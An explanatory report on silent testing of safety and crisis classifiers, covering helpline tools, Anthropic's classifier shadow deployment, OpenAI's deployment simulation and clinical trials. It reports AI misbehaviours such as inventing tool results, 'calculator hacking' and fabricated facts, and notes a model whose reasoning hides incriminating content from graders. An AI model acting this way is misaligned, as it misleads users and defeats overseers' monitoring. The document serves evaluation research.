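Nothing published up to May 2026 shows that FAIIR has gone live. Katherine Hay, then the helpline's chief executive, called it a prototype in *What does a 35-year-old start-up look like?* (about 2024). In May 2025 the Vector Institute still listed introducing FAIIR into frontline work as a future step, and the helpline's report for 2024–2025 mentions it only as a published paper. A year later, Badawi and colleagues wrote that volunteers document the issues themselves at the end of each conversation, which they described as slow and difficult work. They refer to FAIIR as "V1" and chose Llama 3 over Longformer for their own system, so the helpline may launch a successor instead.

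FAIIR is easy to confuse with two other AI tools at the helpline. Kids Help Phone has used automated triage since 2018 to connect high-risk texters with a responder within seconds, as it explained when announcing its partnership with the Vector Institute. Kids Help Phone (2025) also described a generative AI tool for young people, which was still a prototype in October 2025.

### Two crisis classifiers in live use

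Other services have put crisis classifiers into use. Swaminathan, López and colleagues (2023), in *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention*, describe one for patients' chat messages at a large American telehealth provider. It is much simpler than FAIIR, with a keyword filter followed by a logistic regression trained on 721 messages, 32% of which were potential crises, such as suicidal thoughts or domestic violence. Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) reports that the system cut waiting times from 10 hours to under 10 minutes. FAIIR's silent test could not have measured such a benefit.

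The telehealth system's design makes it sensitive to two kinds of change. If the filter discards every message without a listed keyword, new slang for suicide will cause misses that changing the threshold can't fix. Crises are also presumably much rarer in everyday messages than in the training data. If they made up 1% of messages, a score of 0.30 calibrated on data with 32% crises would correspond to a real probability of about 0.9%. Precision therefore has to be measured on everyday messages, not on a test set with the same mix as the training data.

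*Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* evaluates a model that flags possible suicide risk to the moderators of an online support service. In *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support*, the researchers compared its flags with the moderators' own decisions to start the service's suicide-risk procedure:

| | Moderator started the procedure | Moderator did not | Total |
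|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 12,602 | 14,735 | 27,337 |
| Not flagged | 1,799 | 140,666 | 142,465 |
| Total | 14,401 | 155,401 | 169,802 |

Recall is 87.5% and precision is 46.1%. The researchers report 90.3% agreement between the model and the moderators, which they describe as in line with industry standards. But moderators started the procedure in only 8.5% of cases, so a model that never flagged anyone would have agreed with them 91.5% of the time.

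The moderators could see the flags, so the model may have influenced some of the 12,602 agreements, and even the recall is uncertain. The labels in FAIIR's silent test are also noisy, but the classifier did not influence them.

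## Silent tests of safety classifiers and chat models on production traffic

The help-line tests compared a classifier's output with decisions that staff had already recorded. AI companies can run silent tests on far more conversations, but those conversations usually have no labels. Anthropic, which makes the Claude chat models, ran a safety classifier silently on a month of real traffic. OpenAI has tested chat models by having them write new replies to recent conversations.

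### Anthropic's shadow deployment

Anthropic's classifiers block exchanges that could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage version. A probe scores every exchange using the internal activations of Claude Sonnet 4.5. If the score is above a threshold, a second classifier, a fine-tuned language model, also scores the exchange. A weighted average of the two scores then determines whether the exchange is blocked. The training data consist largely of text written by language models, so testing on real traffic is especially important.

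The shadow deployment ran from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries, so it cleared about 99% of what the probe sent.

Even without labels, the 5.5% of exchanges sent to the second classifier is a useful figure. It largely determines the running cost, because the probe costs almost nothing to run and the second classifier is much more expensive. The new system costs about an eighth as much to run as an earlier two-stage version. Testing on a set full of harmful prompts would have overstated the cost, because far more exchanges would have gone to the second classifier.

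### What the flag rate leaves out

As shown earlier, the same flag rate can come with high or low precision and with few or many misses. Both columns in this invented example have 500 flags in a million queries.

| | Good classifier | Bad classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful queries | 450 | 1,000 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 25 |
| False alarms | 100 | 475 |
| Misses | 50 | 975 |
| Flag rate | 0.05% | 0.05% |
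| Precision | 80% | 5% |
| Recall | 89% | 2.5% |

Cunningham and colleagues report no labels for the flagged or unflagged traffic. They separately tested whether people could deliberately get past the classifiers, but such a test can't show what share of harmful queries in ordinary traffic the system catches.

Even if every flag was wrong, the system would have blocked only one query in 2,000 by mistake, so the flag rate may be enough for a company to decide whether the classifier would annoy too many users. But it doesn't show how many harmful queries the classifier missed, since a classifier that never flagged anything would have a flag rate of zero and miss all of them.

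A few hundred labelled flags would be enough to measure precision, but recall is much harder to measure for such a rare class. A search for misses could start with the exchanges that the probe passed to the second stage and the system then cleared. These make up about 5.45% of traffic, and misses are probably more common among them than in the rest.

### Thresholds set on public data

A developer without labelled traffic can set a classifier's threshold by measuring its flag rate on public conversations. Cunningham and colleagues did this for three earlier systems, aiming to flag 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024.

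| System | Rate on WildChat | Rate in production |
|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers for input and output | 0.1% | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads both together | 0.1% | 0.038% |
| Earlier two-stage system | 0.1%* | 0.036% |

*For the second stage alone.

The flag rate on WildChat was 1.4 to 2.8 times the production rate. A team that used WildChat to plan for 1,000 flags per million queries would have received 360 to 730. The first two systems had the same rate on WildChat, but one flagged almost twice as much production traffic as the other. Matching two classifiers' flag rates on public data therefore doesn't ensure that the rates will match in production.

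Part of the gap for the two-stage system comes from its design, because the second stage can flag only exchanges that pass the first. The mix of users and topics probably explains some of the rest. The production rates may also come from different periods. The main text attributes the new system's 0.05% to the month-long shadow run, but according to the appendix, all the production rates, including that one, cover the first week after deployment.

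### The comparison with 0.38%

Anthropic's announcement of the new system, *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, describes the 0.05% as a refusal rate "on harmless queries" and as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. Neither description matches the published measurements. The paper defines the 0.05% as the share of all queries flagged, which includes any correct flags, and the 0.38% is a different measure.

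That figure comes from Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*. They took a random sample of 5,000 conversations from Claude's free and Pro users and measured how much the refusal rate rose when they added the classifiers to the model. The two papers give several rates for production traffic:

| Rate | What it counts | Subject of the classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| 0.38% (2025) | Increase in refusals, per conversation | Chemical weapons |
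| 1.74% (2025) | False positives, as estimated on production traffic | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons |
| 0.073% (2026) | All refusals by a rebuilt version of the older system, per query | Same four kinds |
| 0.05% (2026) | All flags by the new system, per query | Same four kinds |

The 0.38% increase in refusals leaves out conversations that the model would have refused anyway, so it is lower than a flag rate would be. Counting conversations instead of queries raises the figure, because a long conversation has more chances to trigger a flag.

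The thresholds differed too. Sharma and colleagues allowed the classifiers to add up to 0.5 percentage points of refusals on multi-turn WildChat conversations and up to 5% false positives on single-turn ones, while the rebuilt version had to meet the 0.1% target. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from stricter limits on flagging rather than better classifiers. The new system's rate is about 32% lower than the rebuilt version's 0.073% and 97% lower than the 1.74%. The 87% figure comes from comparing two different quantities, so it shouldn't be used to estimate progress.

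The 2025 sample was also far too small to measure a rate of 0.05%. An increase of 0.38% in 5,000 conversations is only 19 conversations, and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the announcement of that system, says the increase was not statistically significant. At a rate of 0.05%, the expected number of flags is

5,000 × 0.0005 = 2.5.

The sample would have an 8% chance of containing no flags. If it contained two, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from about 0.005% to 0.14%, too wide to distinguish a classifier that flags one conversation in 20,000 from one that flags one in 700. Measuring a rate of 0.05% to within 0.01 percentage points takes about 190,000 conversations. A month of production traffic almost certainly exceeds that, so the lack of labels is a much bigger problem for the 2026 figure than sampling error.

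### How OpenAI's Deployment Simulation works

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, apply silent testing to a chat model instead of a classifier. They want to know how often an unreleased model would misbehave in ordinary use. The method is a replay with five steps:

1. The researchers pick random user messages from recent conversations with the current model. They keep everything up to each message and delete everything after it.
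2. The unreleased model writes the next reply, which no user sees.
3. An automated audit searches the replies for new kinds of misbehaviour.
4. Language-model graders check each reply for every known category of misbehaviour. The share they flag in a category is the forecast.
5. After the release, the same graders check the model's real replies, and the researchers compare the rates with the forecasts.

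The conversations come from real use, so the model is unlikely to treat them as a test. When asked to tell real use from tests, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests. For the standard test sets, the figure was at least 98.9%.

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. The 20 categories include hate, unsafe help with self-harm, and false claims about having used a tool. The study included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, and it left out business accounts, conversations with attached files, and temporary chats, which people may prefer for sensitive subjects. The measured rates may therefore not hold for ChatGPT as a whole.

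Williams and colleagues made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the results. They registered a first set on 6 March 2026, before the model's release. They then improved the replay and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates. For earlier models, they ran the simulation long after release.

### How accurate the forecasts were

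The simulation was good at predicting the direction of large changes. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, including all four that concern GPT-5.4. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that earlier models answered badly, was right in seven. With smaller changes included, the simulation was right in 20 of 27 cases and the usual test in 16.

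Predicting the size of a change was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | Real rate, GPT-5.2 | Forecast, GPT-5.4 | Real rate, GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misstating or inventing tool results | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Unsafe help with self-harm or suicide | 5.1 | 5.5 | 3.7 |
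| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched. The simulation predicted that this would become rarer, but it became three times as common, and the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The 12 out of 13 figure excludes this error because it covers only disallowed content.

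The typical error was much smaller. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5, such as 15 or 6.7 for a real rate of 10. Forecasts and real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale.

Some behaviours are more than 100 times as common as others, and their rates often change little, so neither figure shows that the simulation was worth running. Assuming that GPT-5.2's rates would continue predicts GPT-5.4's rates about as well. Calculations from the published rates for GPT-5.4 give a correlation of about 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for this assumption, and a median error of a factor of about 1.5 for both.

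The registered statistical test also showed no overall gain from the simulation over assuming the previous rate. The test scored each forecast by how probable it made the observed counts. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average (p = 0.66), and the result was sensitive to single categories. The April analysis had slightly favoured the simulation, partly because the researchers had entered GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 instead of 267.7.

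Williams and colleagues emphasise the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation was more accurate than the previous rate in eight of these, but in only three of the other nine. Choosing the categories this way favours the simulation, because assuming no change is then wrong by a factor of at least 1.5 in every one, and nobody knows before a release which categories those will be. Still, the simulation can predict changes, which the previous rate cannot, and it correctly predicted that false claims about tools would triple. A developer could use it to decide which behaviours to investigate before a release, without relying on its exact rates.

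### Errors from the replay environment

A forecast can be wrong because users bring different conversations to the new model, or because the replay doesn't reproduce the working system. Williams and colleagues separated the two by also replaying GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after the release. Let F be the forecast from GPT-5.2's conversations, S the simulated rate on GPT-5.4's own conversations, and R the real rate. Then

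F / R = (F / S) × (S / R).

F / S is the effect of the changed conversations. S / R is the effect of the replay environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same for S and R. The Michigan infection study separated the effects of time and the data feed in much the same way.

Most of the largest errors came from differences between the replay environment and the working system. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5 times instead of 21 times. The researchers suspect that the main cause was the software they used to generate replies, which differed from the software that serves users. They have since fixed this.

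Before trusting a replay of a new model, an operator can run the same check by replaying the current model on its own recent conversations. This should reproduce the rates already measured in real use. If it doesn't, the replay needs to be fixed.

Conversations are harder to replay accurately when the model uses tools. A web page may have changed since the original conversation, and an unreleased model that acts on live systems could cause the harm that the test is meant to predict. For coding agents, Williams and colleagues had a second language model simulate the tools' responses, and a third model try to pick the real run from pairs of real and simulated runs. The third model picked the simulated run in 11.6% of pairs when the simulating model had only basic information. This rose to 49.5%, about what guessing would give, when the simulating model could also consult the original run, a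 copy of the code, past tool responses and read-only network services.

### How recent the conversations need to be

Rates also changed while the same model was in use. For the median category, they varied more within a deployment than between deployments, though the opposite was true for the categories that varied most. The researchers sampled conversations from the whole of each earlier deployment, and now think using only the most recent conversations might have worked better.

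This evidence is suggestive at best. OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions during the deployments, so some of the variation may be unrelated to users. Weekly rates are also noisy for rare behaviours. In the GPT-5.2 sample, a behaviour that occurs in one in 10,000 conversations would appear only about three times a week.

Much older data also gave a rough idea of the real rates. The researchers replayed 100,000 WildChat conversations, which were two to three years old, with GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. The estimates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent ChatGPT conversations. The older data were less useful for comparing models. They correctly predicted which of two models would do better 63.9% of the time, where guessing would get 50%.

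The two sources differ in more than age. WildChat's users agreed to publish their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT, so they may have avoided private subjects. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add that about two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages. Errors were much larger for behaviours connected with tools and long tasks, which such short conversations rarely involve. Sheahan and Carroll put the difference at about 37 times. This is hard to reconcile with their average error of 3.6 times across all the misalignment categories, because most of those categories are in the group with the larger errors.

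### What the simulation can miss

OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages, and a failure that occurs once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a simulation of one million. The audit for new kinds of misbehaviour has succeeded only once, when it was run afterwards on simulated GPT-5.1 conversations and found calculator hacking. That is the only significant new misbehaviour that the researchers know of in these releases.

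A forecast can match the later rate perfectly even if the graders miss half of all cases, because the same graders produce both numbers. Comparisons between two models can also mislead if the graders' error rate differs from one model to the other.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks from OpenAI staff, in which GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for more serious misbehaviour than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The graders assigned flags by reading the models' written reasoning. According to the system card, Astra has more control over that reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information in it, so some of the drop in flags could come from misbehaviour that the graders no longer see. OpenAI also warns that staff use differs from customers' use, so the result is better evidence about risks inside the company than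 about the public release.

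## What changes once people see the output

A silent test measures whether a classifier's output is correct. For the output to help anyone, staff must also notice it, believe it and act on it, and the action must work. Joshi and colleagues therefore treat showing a model's output to clinicians as an intervention, and say researchers should measure its effect on patients as they would for a treatment.

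Suppose 100 people who write to a help line are in danger. The classifier flags 80 of them, staff act on half of those flags, and the action helps in half of those cases, so 20 people benefit. If staff acted on only 5% of the flags, two people would benefit, but recall in the silent test would still be 80%.

### Whether staff notice, trust and act on a flag

How a flag appears on screen can matter more than a moderate change in accuracy. In *Risk Model–Guided Clinical Decision Support for Suicide Screening*, Walsh, Ripperger and colleagues (2025) used a model that estimates a patient's risk of attempting suicide in the next 30 days. They had already tested it silently at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. In the hospital's neurology clinics, they randomly assigned 596 visits with an estimated risk of at least 2% to either a pop-up alert plus an icon in the patient's record or the icon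 alone.

Clinicians decided to assess the patient's suicide risk in 42% of visits with the pop-up and 4% of visits with only the icon. The model and threshold were the same for both, so no silent test could have predicted the difference. Only 63 of the 121 assessments that clinicians chose in visits with the pop-up appear in their notes.

Silent testing was more useful for predicting the number of alerts. The earlier silent run implied about 30 flagged patients a week, and the trial had about 23 flagged visits a week. But a count of alerts doesn't measure how long staff spend on each one or how soon they begin to dismiss them. Walsh and colleagues name such alert fatigue as the main drawback of pop-ups. A help line's classifier could have stable precision for a year while responders pay less and less attention to its flags.

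Staff can also trust a classifier too much. Suppose responders working alone recognise 90 of 100 people in danger. A classifier flags 80 of the 100, and responders act on every flag. If they recognised 90% of the 20 people it missed, they would reach 98. But if the absence of a flag reassured them and they recognised only 30% of those 20, they would reach 86, fewer than the 90 they would reach alone. Poursoltan and colleagues point out that close agreement between staff and a model can reflect either justified trust or over-reliance. The operator has to look at what staff do when the model is wrong to tell the two apart.

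Users may change their behaviour too. A young person who learns that certain words can bring the police may avoid them, so the classifier misses more cases, and changing the threshold may not fix this. Someone who has waited an hour may exaggerate to reach a responder sooner, which adds false alarms. Neither has a reason to change what they write during a silent run, because the flags have no consequences.

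### An accurate score that changed almost nothing, and a warning that saved lives

MARS-ED, a randomised trial at a hospital in Maastricht, the Netherlands, tested whether an accurate score changes doctors' decisions. The score, called RISKINDEX, uses age, sex and at least four routine laboratory tests to estimate an emergency patient's risk of dying within 31 days. *Machine learning for risk stratification in the emergency department (MARS-ED) study protocol* (van Dam, van Doorn and colleagues, 2024) reports that the score had reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.98 at three other hospitals.

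Doctors in both groups assessed their patients as usual and then answered questions about them, such as whether they would be surprised if the patient died within 31 days. In the intervention group, a researcher then showed the doctors the score and asked whether they wanted to change the treatment plan.

The trial's report appeared in *Nature Communications* on 1 December 2025, according to a copy of the trial's registration on the website Syfrah. ReachMD's *MARS-ED Trial* (2026) summarises the results for 1,303 patients. The score's AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.73 to 0.76 for the doctors' own judgements. About half the scores were higher or lower than the doctor had expected, but doctors changed the plan for only one of the 644 patients whose score they saw. The 95% interval for that rate extends to about 0.9%, so the true effect on plans was very small. Each group had 45 deaths and similar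 admissions and lengths of stay, though the trial was too small to detect modest differences in most of these outcomes.

The timing probably contributed, because doctors saw the score only after they had a preliminary plan. A predicted risk of death also gives little guidance about what to do. A doctor may agree that a patient is very ill but have no better treatment to offer. The result therefore doesn't rule out a benefit from showing the score earlier or linking it to a specific action.

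In another trial, warning physicians about patients at high risk of dying reduced deaths. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes the model, which read electrocardiograms and alerted the responsible physician. Researchers randomly assigned 15,965 patients of 39 physicians to care with or without these warnings. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the warning group died, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The reduction was mainly among patients whose electrocardiograms the model rated as high risk, as one would expect if the warnings caused it. Among them, the death rate at any given time was about 31% lower with warnings.

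This was the only trial in the review whose main result was a reduction in deaths. It differed from MARS-ED in its patients, its size and how doctors received the output, so comparing the two can't show which difference mattered. But both models predicted death, and a silent test of their accuracy would not have shown which one would save lives.

### How acting on flags changes the measured accuracy

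As noted earlier, a crisis that staff prevent makes a correct warning look like a false alarm. The damage is greater if the operator then retrains the classifier on the new outcomes. Suppose it flags conversations that score at least 0.25. Each month, 100 similar conversations score 0.40, and 40 of these people would have a crisis without extra help:

1. Responders see the flags and prevent half of the crises, so only 20 occur.
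2. The operator concludes that the scores are too high and retrains the classifier. Similar conversations now score 0.20.
3. The classifier no longer flags them. Responders stop giving extra help, and 40 people a month have a crisis again.
4. The next retraining raises the score back to 0.40, and the cycle starts again.

Poursoltan and colleagues warn that operators can mistake the effect of a successful intervention for a decline in the model's performance. Retraining, the usual remedy, would then remove the benefit.

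Retraining can also go wrong when staff accept tags the classifier suggests, because those tags become the labels for the next model. Suppose 50 of 1,000 conversations are about bullying. A classifier suggests the tag for 140 conversations, 40 of them correctly. Responders keep the 40 correct tags, accept half of the 100 wrong ones, and add the tag to five of the ten conversations the classifier missed. The table compares the classifier's performance against these new tags with its true performance.

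| | Against the new tags | True value |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations about bullying | 95 | 50 |
| Precision | 64% (90 of 140) | 29% (40 of 140) |
| Recall | 95% (90 of 95) | 80% (40 of 50) |

A model trained on the new tags would learn that bullying is almost twice as common as it is, and more than half of its examples of bullying would be wrong. Its suggestions could then add more errors to the following year's tags. The operator would see high precision and recall throughout.

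### Withholding the output at random

After launch, the operator can keep a comparison group by hiding the classifier's output for a random share of conversations, such as 10%, while still scoring all of them. The output doesn't directly influence labels or outcomes in that group, so the operator can use them to measure accuracy and train the next model. Comparing outcomes between the two groups also shows whether the output helps.

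Spangler, Morelli and colleagues (2026), in *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch*, used this design at two Swedish ambulance centres. When several low-priority patients were waiting for one ambulance, a model estimated which was at greatest risk. The software stored the scores every time but showed the result in only a random half of cases. The researchers then checked whether the first ambulance had gone to the patient whose vital signs turned out to be worst.

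It had done so in 68.3% of about 625 cases with the result displayed and in 62.5% of a similar number without it. The evidence is borderline (p = 0.047), partly because the study ended with 1,245 cases instead of the planned 1,500.

The dispatchers also knew when a result was hidden, and the researchers expected some to press the button again to try to see it. The software therefore kept the same assignment for repeated requests about the same patients.

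The choice of outcome also protected the comparison, because ambulance crews measured vital signs on arrival, before treating the patient and without knowing whether the dispatcher had seen the model's result. A committee could therefore monitor the model's accuracy in both groups, and the researchers retrained the model early in the study when its performance seemed to be falling.

Researchers can also use a withheld group to test whether prevention explains a lack of bad outcomes. In the suicide-risk trial, the scores averaged about 3.4%, which implies about 19 attempts among the 561 patients within 30 days. The researchers found none in the records. Prevention probably doesn't explain this, because patients with only the icon had no recorded attempts either, and clinicians rarely chose to assess them. The scores were probably too high for these clinics, or the hospital's records missed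 some attempts.

If the classifier works, withholding its output means some people miss help they would have received. Suppose a help line's classifier flags 2,000 people a year, 40% of whom would have a crisis without extra help, and staff can prevent half of those crises. The table shows how many preventable crises would occur if different shares of the flags were withheld, and how much uncertainty would remain about the classifier's precision.

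| Share withheld | Flagged people without a visible flag | Additional crises | Margin of error for precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 100 | 20 | 9.6 points |
| 10% | 200 | 40 | 6.8 points |
| 50% | 1,000 | 200 | 3.0 points |

Withholding the flags is hard to justify once there is good evidence that they prevent crises. It is easier to defend while the benefit is unknown, or when help is scarce. In the Swedish trial, for example, one patient had to wait whether or not the dispatcher saw the result.

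The group whose results are withheld is not quite the same as a service without a classifier. Staff may learn from the visible flags what to look for, and then look for it in the withheld group too. Spangler and colleagues planned to check for this by looking for improvement over time in the withheld group. Staff may also take the absence of a flag as a sign of safety, so the screen should state that no result is available.

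Some designs avoid withholding flags at random. Poursoltan and colleagues suggest regression discontinuity, which compares cases just above the threshold with cases just below it. If the threshold is 0.25, people who score 0.24 and 0.26 should be very similar, but staff see a flag only for those who score 0.26. The comparison gives little evidence about people with much higher scores, who may benefit most. Another option is to launch the classifier at different sites on different dates and compare sites that have it with those still waiting.

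### Whether silent trials should be mandatory

Published silent trials have concentrated on accuracy. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence*, led by Lana Tikhomirov and colleagues at Adelaide University and published in *Nature Health*, included 75 of the 891 articles it found from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all the reported measures were technical, such as AUC, precision and recall. Far fewer studies checked the output against a right answer established in the clinic, and the studies paid relatively little attention to involving staff or to how people would interact with the tool.

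Part of this gap is inherent in silent testing, since staff can't misuse output they never see. Researchers can still ask staff how they would use the output, or show it to people who are not treating the patient, as in the intensive care protocol described earlier.

There is also little evidence from after launch. El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, searched four databases and found only 18 studies of medical AI after development, not all of which involved tools in live use. Problems in those studies included signs of over-reliance, extra work and poor fit with daily routines. The search excluded preprints and companies' own reports, so more evidence probably exists.

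Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that researchers are calling for international standards for silent trials. Melissa McCradden, a co-author who leads Project CANAIRI, wants the trials to be a mandatory part of adopting AI tools in medicine. She argues that a tool that works in one hospital may fail in another, and that silent trials can reveal this with little risk to patients.

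The main argument against requiring silent testing is that it delays useful tools. If the electrocardiogram warnings worked equally well elsewhere, a hospital with 500 similar patients a month would have about ten more deaths during a three-month silent run than if it had used the warnings from the start. But nobody can know beforehand that a tool will work at a new hospital, and a faulty one can also cause deaths.

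A silent run is worth the delay when

p × H × M > (1 − p) × B × T,

where p is the chance of a serious fault that the run would catch, H the monthly harm from that fault in live use, M the number of months before staff would notice it, B the monthly benefit of a sound tool, and T the length of the run in months. Suppose p is 20%, a sound tool prevents five crises a month and a faulty one causes five. A three-month run is then worthwhile only if the fault would otherwise go unnoticed for more than a year. For a one-month run, the break-even point is four months.

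The case for a mandate therefore depends heavily on how visible the faults are. Staff would soon notice a classifier that flagged everyone, as the kidney ultrasound model did. They might not notice for years that a classifier was missing a new expression for suicide, especially if they had stopped reading unflagged conversations. A mandate makes the most sense for tools that replace human checks or decide who gets help first. It is harder to justify for a tool that suggests tags for finished conversations, because its mistakes do less harm.

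Requiring silent trials without setting standards for them could also achieve little, because a trial that reported only AUC would comply. A useful standard would require a minimum number of true cases, rather than a minimum length, and a test of the live data feed. Where delay would do harm, a service could follow a short silent run with a launch that withholds the output at random, so some users benefit while testing continues.
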